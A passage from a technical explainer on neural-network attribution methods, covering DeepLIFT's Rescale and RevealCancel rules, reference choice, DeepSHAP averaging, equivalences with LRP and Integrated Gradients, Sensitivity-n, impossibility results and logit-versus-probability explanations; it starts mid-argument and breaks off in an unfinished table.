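For the input (3, 2) and the reference (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 2. The sum inside the ReLU and the ReLU's output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. Through the ReLU, i₁ contributes 3 and i₂ contributes −2. The output is i₁ minus the ReLU's output, so i₁ gets 3 − 3 = 0 and i₂ gets 2. The smaller input gets all the credit, although the minimum would have stayed at 0 if the larger one had stayed at 0. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients give the same result.

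The example also weakens the 2017 paper's claim that differences from a reference avoid sudden jumps. Rescale attributes the output entirely to i₂ at (2.01, 2) and entirely to i₁ at (1.99, 2). The claim holds for the single threshold unit but not for whole networks.

The RevealCancel rule treats positive and negative inputs separately. Let Δs⁺ be the sum of all positive terms wᵢΔxᵢ that enter a unit, and Δs⁻ the sum of all negative ones. The rule splits the change in the unit's output into two parts:

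Δh⁺ = ½ [f(s⁰ + Δs⁺) − f(s⁰)] + ½ [f(s⁰ + Δs⁻ + Δs⁺) − f(s⁰ + Δs⁻)],

Δh⁻ = ½ [f(s⁰ + Δs⁻) − f(s⁰)] + ½ [f(s⁰ + Δs⁺ + Δs⁻) − f(s⁰ + Δs⁺)].

Δh⁺ is the effect of adding the positive terms, averaged over adding them before and after the negative terms. Δh⁻ is the same average for the negative terms. Each input receives a share of Δh⁺ or Δh⁻ proportional to its term.

For the minimum at (3, 2), Δs⁺ = 3 and Δs⁻ = −2. The formulas give Δh⁺ = ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2 and Δh⁻ = ½ · 0 + ½ · (−2) = −1. The output subtracts Δh⁺ and Δh⁻, so i₁ gets 3 − 2 = 1 and i₂ gets −(−1) = 1. In general, each input gets half of the minimum, so the jump disappears.

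The averaging comes from the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders of switching the features from their reference values to their actual values. RevealCancel applies this to two groups of inputs at each unit, so it only approximates the Shapley values. For example, take ReLU(i₁ + i₂ − 1) at (1, 0.5) with reference (0, 0). Neither input has any effect alone and together they produce 0.5, so their Shapley values are 0.25 each. Both inputs are positive, so RevealCancel puts them in one group and divides the 0.5 in proportion to their size, as 0.33 and 0.17.

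Rescale is preferable in some cases. If a unit is off at both the reference and the actual input, Rescale passes nothing through it. But RevealCancel may pass a positive contribution to one input and an equal negative one to another, because the unit would have fired if only the positive inputs had changed. When the input to such a unit is just noise, this makes the attribution noisier.

### Choosing the reference

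DeepLIFT's rules do not specify which reference to use, so the user must choose one. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" and to draw on knowledge of the field. The two-hidden-unit network, again at (2, 1) where y = 5, shows how much the contribution scores depend on this choice.

| Reference | Output at reference | Change to explain | Rescale | RevealCancel |
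|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | (6, −1) | (5, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 6 | −1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

With reference (0, 0), Rescale gives the same result as LRP's proportional rule. RevealCancel gives (5, 0), the average of (6, −1) and (4, 1), which are the results of changing the two features in either order. The feature x₂ does affect the output, but its contributions of −1 and +1 average to zero. Users of kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the software from Anshul Kundaje's laboratory at Stanford, could miss such an effect if they follow its documentation and read scores near zero as a sign that an input hardly influences the output.

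The same documentation suggests choosing a reference that keeps the properties the user doesn't care about and scrambles the ones of interest. On CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs, using a blurred copy of the image as the reference highlighted the outlines of objects. A black reference gave more confusing results, possibly because the network was also responding to color. The developers advise checking that the network's output on the reference is as expected, and they concede that finding the best reference "is still an open problem".

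If the reference is a black image, a black pixel's contribution is zero whatever the network does with it, because the pixel does not differ from the reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, looked for this effect in a CIFAR10 classifier with 75.56% accuracy. Dark pixels received little attribution with the black reference, even where they formed an important part of the object, but received a large share when the references were 1,000 random training images.

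The opposite error is also possible. In a discussion of Integrated Gradients, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a variable may look important simply because its value is the furthest from the baseline.

In some applications, the choice of reference has a natural meaning. Chen and colleagues also trained a network on US health survey data to predict whether a person would die within fifteen years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex mattered most. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more, because he was more active than most men his age. An epidemiologist would probably find the second comparison more useful. Neither comparison describes the network better, and someone who sees only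 the list of attributions cannot tell which one produced it.

### Averaging over references

When no single reference stands out, users can compute attributions against many and average them. DeepSHAP makes this systematic. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) as a fast way to approximate Shapley values by combining exact values for small components of a network with DeepLIFT's backward pass. The original version used one reference, the average of the inputs. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, replaced it with an average over attributions:

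φᵢ(x) = (1/|D|) · Σ φᵢ(x, x′), summed over all references x′ in a set D.

They proved that this average gives the correct Shapley values for the set D if each φᵢ(x, x′) is a correct Shapley value for the single reference x′.

The condition matters in practice because DeepSHAP's software handles ReLUs with the Rescale rule and does not support RevealCancel. In the two-hidden-unit network, let D contain (0, 0) and (0, 1). The correct Shapley values are (4.5, 0). DeepSHAP averages the Rescale results (6, −1) and (4, 0) to get (5, −0.5). The old version, a single DeepLIFT pass with the mean reference (0, 0.5), gives about (4.67, −0.17), which is closer to the correct values. The example shows that averaging cannot remove an error that Rescale makes for each reference, but not that the old version is better in general.

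The stronger practical argument for averaging attributions over several references seems to be that the references can be real inputs. The average of many photographs is a gray blur, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to its response to photographs. However, computing time grows in proportion to the number of references.

### Turning one digit into another

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues used MNIST to compare several attribution methods, whereas the 2015 tests on the dataset ranked pixels by LRP alone. They trained a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, which classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They computed attributions for its logits rather than its probabilities. The reference was an all-black image, which matches the background of the digits.

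The task was to turn a digit of one class into another by erasing pixels, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, the researchers subtracted its attribution for the target class from its attribution for the original class. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image. They measured success by the change in the log-odds between the two classes (the difference between their logits). They repeated this for 1,000 test images of the original class.

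DeepLIFT with RevealCancel at every layer produced the largest shifts toward the target class. Using Rescale in some layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input, and using 10 steps instead of 5 made little difference. The team inferred that saturation and thresholds are not common problems on MNIST. If so, this experiment barely tests the failures that motivated DeepLIFT, and the advantage must come from how RevealCancel handles inputs that cancel. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU, did poorly, perhaps because those signals help distinguish classes.

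This is a better test than looking at heatmaps because it checks whether a ranking predicts how the network responds to a changed image. It also compares two classes directly. But the results appear only as box plots, without a table of average shifts, and they come from one network and a simple dataset. Erasing a pixel also sets it to its reference value, so the test favors methods that compare an input with a reference, as DeepLIFT does. However, Integrated Gradients used the same reference, and zero is the implicit reference of gradient × input, so this should not have favored DeepLIFT over either method.

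The team tested gradient × input instead of LRP itself, reasoning that the original LRP rules are equivalent to it up to a scaling factor. They also knew of no LRP software that ran on graphics processors. The experiment therefore does not show how DeepLIFT compares with LRP's αβ rule or with the later combinations of rules.

### Finding motifs in simulated DNA

Researchers can choose which letters matter in simulated DNA, whereas digits have no agreed list of important pixels. DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and proteins that regulate genes bind to short patterns in it called motifs. Shrikumar and her co-workers first tested DeepLIFT on simulated DNA in 2016, using 200-letter sequences. Positive examples contained both "GATA" and "CAGATG", and negative examples contained only one. In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient × input missed "GATA".

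For the more elaborate 2017 simulation, the researchers drew random sequences of 200 letters, with probabilities of 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G. They inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned to predict whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was present, and whether TAL1 was present. The reference gave each position the background frequencies of the four letters.

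For each test sequence, the team took the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the attributions of the letters in each stretch. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores in the TAL1 task and low scores in the GATA1 task, with higher scores for stronger matches. In the task that requires both, each motif should score higher when the other is also present.

Guided Backpropagation, multiplied by the input, wrongly gave TAL1 positive scores in the GATA1 task and did not show that the two motifs work together. Gradient × input had the threshold problem. Its scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength but barely distinguished good matches from very good ones above that point, so some weak chance matches received too much credit.

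The most informative result came from the task that requires both motifs. Even when a sequence contained both, Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave strong TAL1 matches a total attribution of zero or less. RevealCancel never did. This makes sense because requiring both motifs resembles taking a minimum, where Rescale ignores one of the inputs. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers, where many units are motif detectors with no match, gave the cleanest attributions.

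This supports the theory behind RevealCancel, but the rule's inventors also designed the simulation, and its logic is close to their motivating example. In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) acknowledge that conclusions from such simple simulations may not carry over to real regulatory DNA, which is messier. They built five datasets from real sequences, keeping the detected motifs in place and shuffling everything else. The sequences without the target activity also contained motifs, so a network had to learn the motifs' positions and combinations.

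On these datasets, Integrated Gradients sometimes did worse than plain gradient × input, probably because its path runs through mixtures of letters that are not DNA sequences, on which the logits behaved erratically. DeepLIFT with Rescale runs the network only on the input and the reference, so it avoids these mixtures if the reference is itself a shuffled sequence.

### Current use in genomics

Genomics has since become one of DeepLIFT's main applications. In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026) used DeepLIFT to study how DNA sequence controls accessibility, which is how open a stretch of DNA is to the proteins that bind it. They measured accessibility in 817,740 cells from 12 fetal organs and trained 945 networks, five for each of 189 cell types, to predict it from DNA sequences 2,114 letters long.

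For each window, DeepLIFT gave every letter a contribution to the predicted accessibility, and the team averaged these scores over the five networks. According to the paper on the underlying model, *ChromBPNet*, the software creates 20 references by shuffling each sequence while preserving how often each pair of neighboring letters occurs, then averages the contributions over them. This follows the principle that a reference should remove the features of interest, here the motifs, and keep the rest, here the sequence's general composition.

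A second program grouped recurring stretches with high scores into 508 motifs. Positive contributions from 493 of them suggest that they open the DNA, while the other 15 had negative contributions. Liu and colleagues checked the signs by removing 1,000 instances of each motif from the input. Predicted accessibility fell when they removed positive motifs and rose slightly when they removed negative ones, so the signs described the networks correctly on average. Natural genetic variants provided evidence about the biology. Variants that overlap positive motifs tended to lower gene activity, and those that overlap negative motifs tended to raise it.

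Checking summation to delta can also reveal software errors that a plausible-looking plot would hide. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a guide to the genomics package tangermeme, which Liu and colleagues used, describes a network whose contributions missed the required total by between 0.66 and 1.40 because the program had treated a custom nonlinear layer as linear. Once the user registered the layer correctly, the error fell to around 10⁻⁷.

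DeepLIFT assigns a score to each letter but none to a pair, so Liu and colleagues used a different method to test whether pairs of motifs cooperate. They inserted the two motifs into 100 background sequences, separately and together, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. Of 138 pairs, 67 had a joint effect clearly greater than the sum, including a pair from the GATA and TAL families, the same combination as in the 2017 simulation. The researchers then used DeepLIFT to check the edited sequences. For 18 pairs, the letters with high contributions were not the ones they had inserted, and they left those pairs unclassified.

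## Where LRP, DeepLIFT and the gradient agree

Shrikumar and colleagues left LRP out of their digit experiment because they considered it equivalent to gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues worked out when the two are equivalent, using LRP's ε rule (ε-LRP), in a comparison that also included Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

### The modified chain rule

Backpropagation multiplies the weights and the slopes of the nonlinearities along every path between a feature and the class score S. Write σ for a nonlinearity and s for the sum that enters it, including the bias. Ancona and colleagues replace the slope σ′(s) with a general factor g:

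∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ = Σ (product of the weights on the path) · (product of the factors g on the path), summed over all paths from xᵢ to S.

Each method has its own g. In the table, s⁰ and x⁰ are the values at the reference.

| Method | Factor g at each nonlinearity | Attribution of feature i |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | σ′(s) | xᵢ · ∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ |
| ε-LRP | σ(s) / s | xᵢ · ∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | (σ(s) − σ(s⁰)) / (s − s⁰) | (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) · ∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ |

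A programmer can therefore implement either method in standard software with a few lines of code that override the derivative of each nonlinearity.

The DeepLIFT row restates its chain rule for multipliers. The LRP row takes a short argument, which works backward from the output. Suppose that the relevance of neuron j equals its output times its modified derivative, Rⱼ = aⱼGⱼ. This holds for the target logit, whose relevance is its own value and whose G is 1. If ε is negligible, neuron j then sends neuron i the message

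Mᵢⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / sⱼ) · aⱼGⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ / sⱼ) · Gⱼ.

The ratio aⱼ / sⱼ is σ(sⱼ) / sⱼ, the factor in the table. Adding up the messages gives Rᵢ = aᵢGᵢ, so the same relation holds one layer down and, by repeating the step, at the input.

For a ReLU, σ(s) / s is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as its derivative. In a ReLU network the modified derivative is therefore the ordinary gradient, and ε-LRP is gradient × input. In the two-hidden-unit network used earlier, the gradient at (2, 1) is (3, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives (6, −1), the same result as LRP's proportional rule. This equivalence is somewhat awkward because LRP's inventors had argued that the gradient at the input does not explain a prediction.

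The result holds only if the sum sⱼ includes the bias, so that the bias keeps its share of the relevance, and ε is negligible. With a larger ε, the factor of an active ReLU is s / (s + ε), which damps weakly active units the most. In the same network, ε = 1 gives the hidden units factors of ½ and ¾, which is why (6, −1) became (3.5, −0.25).

The methods disagree for other nonlinearities. The hyperbolic tangent is nearly flat at s = 2, where its derivative is about 0.07, but LRP's ratio there is 0.48. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, causes a worse problem because it equals ½ at zero. At s = 0.01, LRP divides 0.5025 by 0.01 and gets a factor of about 50, although the derivative is only 0.25. A few units with small sums can therefore dominate the attribution. DeepLIFT with s⁰ = 0 divides the change of 0.0025 by 0.01 and gets 0.25, which matches the derivative.

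If a network has no biases and its nonlinearities map zero to zero, an all-zero reference gives s⁰ = 0 at every unit, and DeepLIFT's ratio reduces to LRP's. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking the input toward zero never switches a unit on or off, so the gradient stays constant along the path used by Integrated Gradients. LRP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input then all give the same numbers. Biases end this agreement. In the saturated network from the discussion of DeepLIFT, for example, gradient × input gives both inputs zero, while DeepLIFT gives them ½ each.

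### Average slopes

DeepLIFT's ratio is the average slope of the nonlinearity between s⁰ and s. DeepLIFT multiplies these averages together, whereas Integrated Gradients multiplies the actual slopes at each point of the path and averages the products. The two procedures can give different results. Consider

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) − 1)

at (1, 2), with reference (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT assigns ½ to each feature. Along the straight path, however, the outer ReLU is on only for the last third, when x₂ is changing twice as fast as x₁, so Integrated Gradients assigns ⅓ and ⅔.

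Products of units cause a more serious failure. Ancona and colleagues use the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) and keep the ordinary derivative for the multiplication. At (2, 1) the output is 1, but with an all-zero reference DeepLIFT gives each feature 1, for a total of 2. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network for text and other sequences, contain many such products in their gates, so this version of DeepLIFT is not complete for them.

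### Linear models

A linear model has no nonlinearities whose derivatives LRP and DeepLIFT could replace, so every version of the chain rule returns the coefficient. The gradient is constant, so the average that Integrated Gradients takes is also the coefficient. With a zero reference, all of these methods give feature i its coefficient times its value. Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in the output, gives the same result.

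The agreement does not extend to LRP's αβ rule. If a linear score has the terms 3 and −1, the rule assigns them 2 and 0 when α = 1 and β = 0, and 4 and −2 when α = 2 and β = −1.

Even in a linear model, the gradient and gradient × input measure different things. Suppose two investments produce a final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient × input shows that the first contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and gradient × input a global one. Many disputes about which method is right seem to come from confusing the two.

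### Sensitivity-n

To compare the methods on networks that are not linear, Ancona and colleagues introduced a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution has it if, for every set of n features, the attributions in the set sum to the change in the output when all n features become zero:

Σ Rᵢ (over i in the set) = S(x) − S(x with the set at zero).

When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero reference. Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction.

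No attribution with one number per feature can satisfy the property for every n once features interact. Sensitivity-1 already fixes each number, because Rᵢ must be the effect of removing feature i alone. For two features, Sensitivity-2 then requires that

S(x) − S(x without i and j) = [S(x) − S(x without i)] + [S(x) − S(x without j)].

The product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) fails this test: the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.

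The published proof assumes that every nonlinear model contains a pair of features like this, which is not quite right. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of three features is present. When all three are present, removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so no pair is of this kind. But removing all three lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-3 contradict each other. The proof's conclusion still holds because larger sets must satisfy the same kind of equation as pairs. The obstacle is interaction between features, not nonlinearity itself. For x₁² + x₂² at (1, 1), the attributions (1, 1) satisfy Sensitivity-n for both values of n, although gradient × input gives (2, 2).

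### What the experiments found

Since no method can pass for every n, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For each input, they picked 100 random subsets of n features, zeroed each subset, and correlated the change in the output with the sum of the subset's attributions. They averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per dataset and varied n from one to about 80% of the features.

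For MNIST images, the team trained a fully connected and a convolutional network with each of four nonlinearities. They also used a convolutional network for CIFAR10 and the much larger Inception V3 network for ImageNet. For text, they used a shallow network and an LSTM to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and both were right 87.3% of the time.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients behaved almost identically except on the LSTM, so DeepLIFT is a good, faster substitute in networks that don't multiply activations together. As the theory predicts, ε-LRP matched gradient × input in the ReLU networks and failed with the sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU), which are both above zero at s = 0. On the shallow review classifier, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n. This network had learned to add up the effects of individual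 words with little regard for context.

Occlusion-1 was best for single features and got worse as n, the number of features removed together, grew. Several pixels in a region can matter together even if none matters much alone. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels of a zero one by one on an MNIST network with sigmoids, Occlusion-1's ranking lowered the score faster at first, but Integrated Gradients did better after about 20 pixels. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

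Sensitivity-n requires attributions to have the right size, but the correlation doesn't test this, because doubling every attribution leaves it unchanged. The replacement value of zero is also not entirely neutral, because the team scaled pixels to run from −1 to 1. Zero is therefore mid-gray, and "removing" a piece of MNIST's black background lightens it.

### How the methods share joint effects

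Sensitivity-n shows that interactions between features cause problems for attribution methods, but not how each method handles them. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a Taylor expansion of the network around the reference. Each term in the expansion is either an independent effect, which involves a single feature, or an interaction effect, which involves several. An attribution method is then a way of dividing these effects among the features.

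Their example is a classifier that recognizes a study room from the objects in it:

f = 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book,

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three present, the score is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects have a joint effect of 2. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and the lamp get ⅔ each. Occlusion-1 gives the whole joint effect to every object involved, for attributions of 5, 2 and 2. These sum to 9.

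Integrated Gradients divides a joint effect according to the power of each feature in it. For a term x₁²x₂x₃², the shares are ⅖, ⅕ and ⅖, where the Shapley value would give a third to each. Deng and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT Rescale does the same within a layer. The second-order term for a unit with two inputs shows how. If the inputs change the unit's sum by Δ₁ and Δ₂, this term is proportional to

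(Δ₁ + Δ₂)² = Δ₁² + 2Δ₁Δ₂ + Δ₂².

If the first input gets its own square and half of the joint term, its contribution is Δ₁² + Δ₁Δ₂ = Δ₁(Δ₁ + Δ₂). Its share of the total is then Δ₁ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂), the same proportion that Rescale uses.

The result does not extend to a whole network, where it would imply that DeepLIFT always equals Integrated Gradients. The two methods differ in the example where one gives attributions of ½ and ½ and the other gives ⅓ and ⅔. Deng and colleagues checked their formulas numerically for seven methods and found average errors of at most 2.69%. They left out LRP and DeepLIFT because the theory for these two mainly describes single layers.

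They then judge the fourteen methods by three principles: an attribution should cover nearly all of the expansion, assign no part of an effect to features that aren't involved in it, and distribute every effect exactly once. DeepLIFT satisfies all three with either of its rules. LRP's αβ rule violates the second, because positive inputs can receive part of an effect that arises only among negative ones. ε-LRP and gradient × input violate the first, because they keep only first-order terms.

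This last verdict needs qualifying because the first-order term in the theorem uses the derivative at the input, whereas the expansion for the other methods uses derivatives at the reference. In the study-room example, the derivatives at the input are 5, 2 and 2, so gradient × input counts the joint effect three times instead of ignoring it. Gradient × input still misallocates the effect, but a user who expected it to leave out interactions would misread the scores.

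### An impossibility theorem

A method can share out every effect exactly once and still leave basic questions about the model unanswered. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, any complete and linear method can fail to improve on random guessing when users try to infer something definite from an attribution, such as whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly.

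Completeness here means that the attributions sum to the output minus its average over some reference data. Linearity matters for models that add up separate functions of single features, where each feature's attribution should come only from its own function. Together, the two properties reduce the problem to one feature, and two functions are enough to show what goes wrong:

f(x) = ½ · ReLU(x),  g(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 3 · ReLU(x − 1).

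Let the input be 2 and the reference 0. Both f and g equal 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 in each case. But near x = 2, f has slope ½ and g has slope −1, so the attribution doesn't show which way the output will move when x changes. Adding more features doesn't help, since linearity keeps their attributions separate.

The theorem assumes that the class of models includes functions whose slope can change between the reference and the input, as it can in ReLU networks with biases. It also assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the neighborhood in question. It therefore doesn't apply to linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere, or to the plain gradient when the question is about very small changes, because the gradient measures the effect of such changes. The result concerns the worst case, so it rules out a general guarantee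 but doesn't show how often users of trained networks are misled.

Bilodeau and colleagues name Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes DeepSHAP, but not LRP or DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT has the same problem, since it gives 1 for both functions in the example. ε-LRP gives 1 for f and −2 for g, and the sign correctly shows the local direction. This is possible only because ε-LRP is not complete, and for g the bias absorbs the remaining 3. An attribution cannot in general both track the slope at the input and add up to the total change.

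One response is to give up completeness, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues is too restrictive an axiom. The paper keeps only linearity and builds attributions for complicated models from those of very simple ones. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, in which users first define the question and then, where possible, answer it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For f and g, a single extra run at x = 2.1 would answer the question.

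### A test on known equations

For most networks, nobody knows what a correct attribution would look like. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, from August 2026, gets around this with the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection that is a standard example of chaos:

dx/dt = 10(y − x),  dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The state (x, y, z) circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. In the corridor between the lobes, a tiny change in the state can determine which one it circles next. The researchers trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

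Because they knew the equations, they could compute the true derivatives of the future state with respect to the present one. They used these to build three references: the derivatives themselves, the derivatives multiplied by the state, and the derivatives averaged along a path from the mean state. The first corresponds to the gradient, the second to gradient × input and LRP, and the third to Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. The study did not include DeepLIFT.

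At 500 sampled states, the signed attributions fell into the same three groups. Gradient × input had a correlation of 0.95 with LRP under both the ε and the γ rule, but only 0.68 when the researchers used α = 1 and β = 0. They had changed the rule only in the layer next to the output and kept the ε rule elsewhere. The correlation with the ε rule was slightly below 1, presumably because they set ε to 0.1, which is large enough to damp weakly active units. The plain gradient was almost uncorrelated with the gradient × input group (−0.08 to 0.02), so the distinction between local and global attributions has large practical effects even with three inputs.

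Each group agreed best with its own reference. Apart from the αβ variant, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those of the matching reference, compared with 0.19 to 0.33 for a mismatched one. This shows that the network learned derivatives close to the true ones. Since each reference applies the same formula to the real equations, the agreement is not evidence that any of the formulas divides credit correctly.

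Surprisingly, the explanations agreed least with the physics inside the lobes, where the network forecast best, and agreed better in the unstable corridor, where its errors were larger. The researchers suggest that errors grow slowly inside the lobes, so a network can forecast well there even if it has learned the wrong response to changes in its inputs. They have not yet tested whether this happens in operational weather models, which have far more variables and no exact equations to compare against.

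## Explaining one class among many

The Lorenz network predicts three quantities, and a user can explain each separately. In a classifier with a softmax output, one class's probability can rise only if others fall. The user therefore has to choose whether to explain a class's logit, its probability, or the gap between that class and the others, and this choice can reverse the ranking of the features.

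### Why DeepLIFT explains logits

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit, and illustrate why with a sigmoid output σ(x₁ + x₂). Both features have a reference value of 0, so the reference output is 0.5. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the output rises to almost 1, and x₁ receives the whole change of 0.5. If both features are 100, the output is still almost 1, and each feature receives 0.25. The score of x₁ halves although x₁ has not changed. If DeepLIFT explains the logit x₁ + x₂ instead, x₁ contributes 100 in both cases.

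The smaller score makes sense because two features now share the total rise of 0.5 in probability. But it is misleading when someone compares attributions across inputs, because a feature can supply more evidence and receive a lower score. In the 2017 version of the example, x₁ receives 0.5 when it is 50 and acts alone, but 0.25 when it is 100 and x₂ is also 100.

With a single sigmoid output, the logit determines the probability, so explaining the logit leaves out no other class. With a softmax, DeepLIFT also credits features that raise every logit equally and so change no probability. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's mean contribution over all n classes:

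C′(x, z_c) = C(x, z_c) − (1/n) · Σⱼ C(x, zⱼ).

A feature that contributes equally to every logit now scores zero. Subtracting the mean across classes from the last layer's weights before the backward pass has the same effect and needs only one pass. The kundajelab software's documentation suggests this step but leaves it to the user, so published DeepLIFT scores for softmax classifiers may not include it.

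### Shared terms in the logits

Shift invariance also holds when the amount added to the logits is any function g(x) of the input, as long as every logit receives the same value. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding g(x) changes the gradient of every logit by ∇g(x) but leaves every probability and its gradient unchanged. A suitable g can therefore give a logit's gradient any pattern. They conclude that a single logit is meaningless on its own as a description of how the network tells classes apart.

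LRP and DeepLIFT have the same problem, since both divide up a logit that now includes g. DeepLIFT's step of subtracting the mean contribution across classes removes g, because g contributes equally to every class.

Logit gradients often highlight the object in a photograph, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also describe which inputs are typical. One can read exp(z_k(x)), divided by a constant, as the joint probability density of input x and class k. The softmax then gives the probability of each class for that input. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of z_k shows which changes would make the input more typical of class k. Adding g(x) changes which inputs count as typical without changing the model's classifications.

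They tested this idea on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer network that reached 78.01% accuracy. They also trained three networks with different penalties. One penalty brought the network's implied density closer to the data, one moved it further away, and one discouraged large gradients. To judge the explanations, they replaced the pixels whose gradients were smallest and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least for the density-matched and gradient-penalized networks, and most for the network whose density was moved away from the data.

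In a further test, they used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's inputs. The density-matched network's gradients identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's did. This is hard to explain if a gradient map mainly describes the network that produced it. The improvement may come from smoother gradients rather than the density matching itself, because matching the density also penalizes large gradients, and the network with only a gradient penalty did about as well.

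Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that pixel-removal tests measure changes in probability or accuracy instead of the logit. Otherwise, an attribution would score better for tracking g. They list the experiments of Ancona and colleagues among those that used logits.

Using the training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct class, removes the freedom to add g but does not make gradients fully reliable. Adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating function ε·sin(mx) to the loss changes its value by at most ε, but can change its gradient by an amount proportional to mε, which grows without limit as m increases. Unlike adding the shared term g, this slightly alters the predictions. The problem applies to gradients in general and does not depend on the softmax.

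### An altered classifier

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a shared term into a real network, VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations of all channels in the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. The altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original for every image.

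They explained both networks with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap by weighting the channels of a late convolutional layer by their average gradients. The heatmap for a soccer ball lay on the ball in the original network, but the one computed from the altered network's logit moved to the top-left corner. It stayed there when they computed it for the class "maze" instead, and the same happened with a picture of a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probability were the same for both networks.

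The demonstration consists of a few pictures, but it does not need a large sample because the algebra guarantees that the probabilities and their gradients stay the same. Lerma and Lucas say that their argument extends easily to LRP and DeepLIFT, although they tested only Grad-CAM. It extends to DeepLIFT because the added term contributes to the target logit whenever the corner's activations differ from their reference values, and the backward pass assigns that contribution to the pixels that affect the corner.

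Further training would not remove the alteration, because the added term does not affect the loss and so receives no gradient. Someone could therefore upload an altered model to a public repository, and no test of its predictions would expose the change. Inspecting the architecture would reveal it, because the alteration adds a direct connection from the pooling layer to the logits.

### Three rankings of two features

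The three-class example from the beginning shows what the corrections do. Its logits are

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = 2x₁,  z₃ = 0,

and at (1, 1) the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The features contribute (2, 1) to the logit of class 1, (2, 0) to that of class 2 and (0, 0) to that of class 3.

DeepLIFT's correction subtracts the mean contributions over the three classes, (1.33, 0.33), from (2, 1), which leaves (0.67, 0.67). Weighting each class by its probability instead gives a mean of 0.705 · 2 + 0.260 · 2 = 1.93 for x₁ and 0.705 · 1 = 0.71 for x₂. Subtracting these leaves (0.07, 0.29).

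Adding 5x₁ to every logit shows which versions depend on a shared term.

| Explanation of class 1 | Original model | With 5x₁ added to every logit |
|---|---|---|
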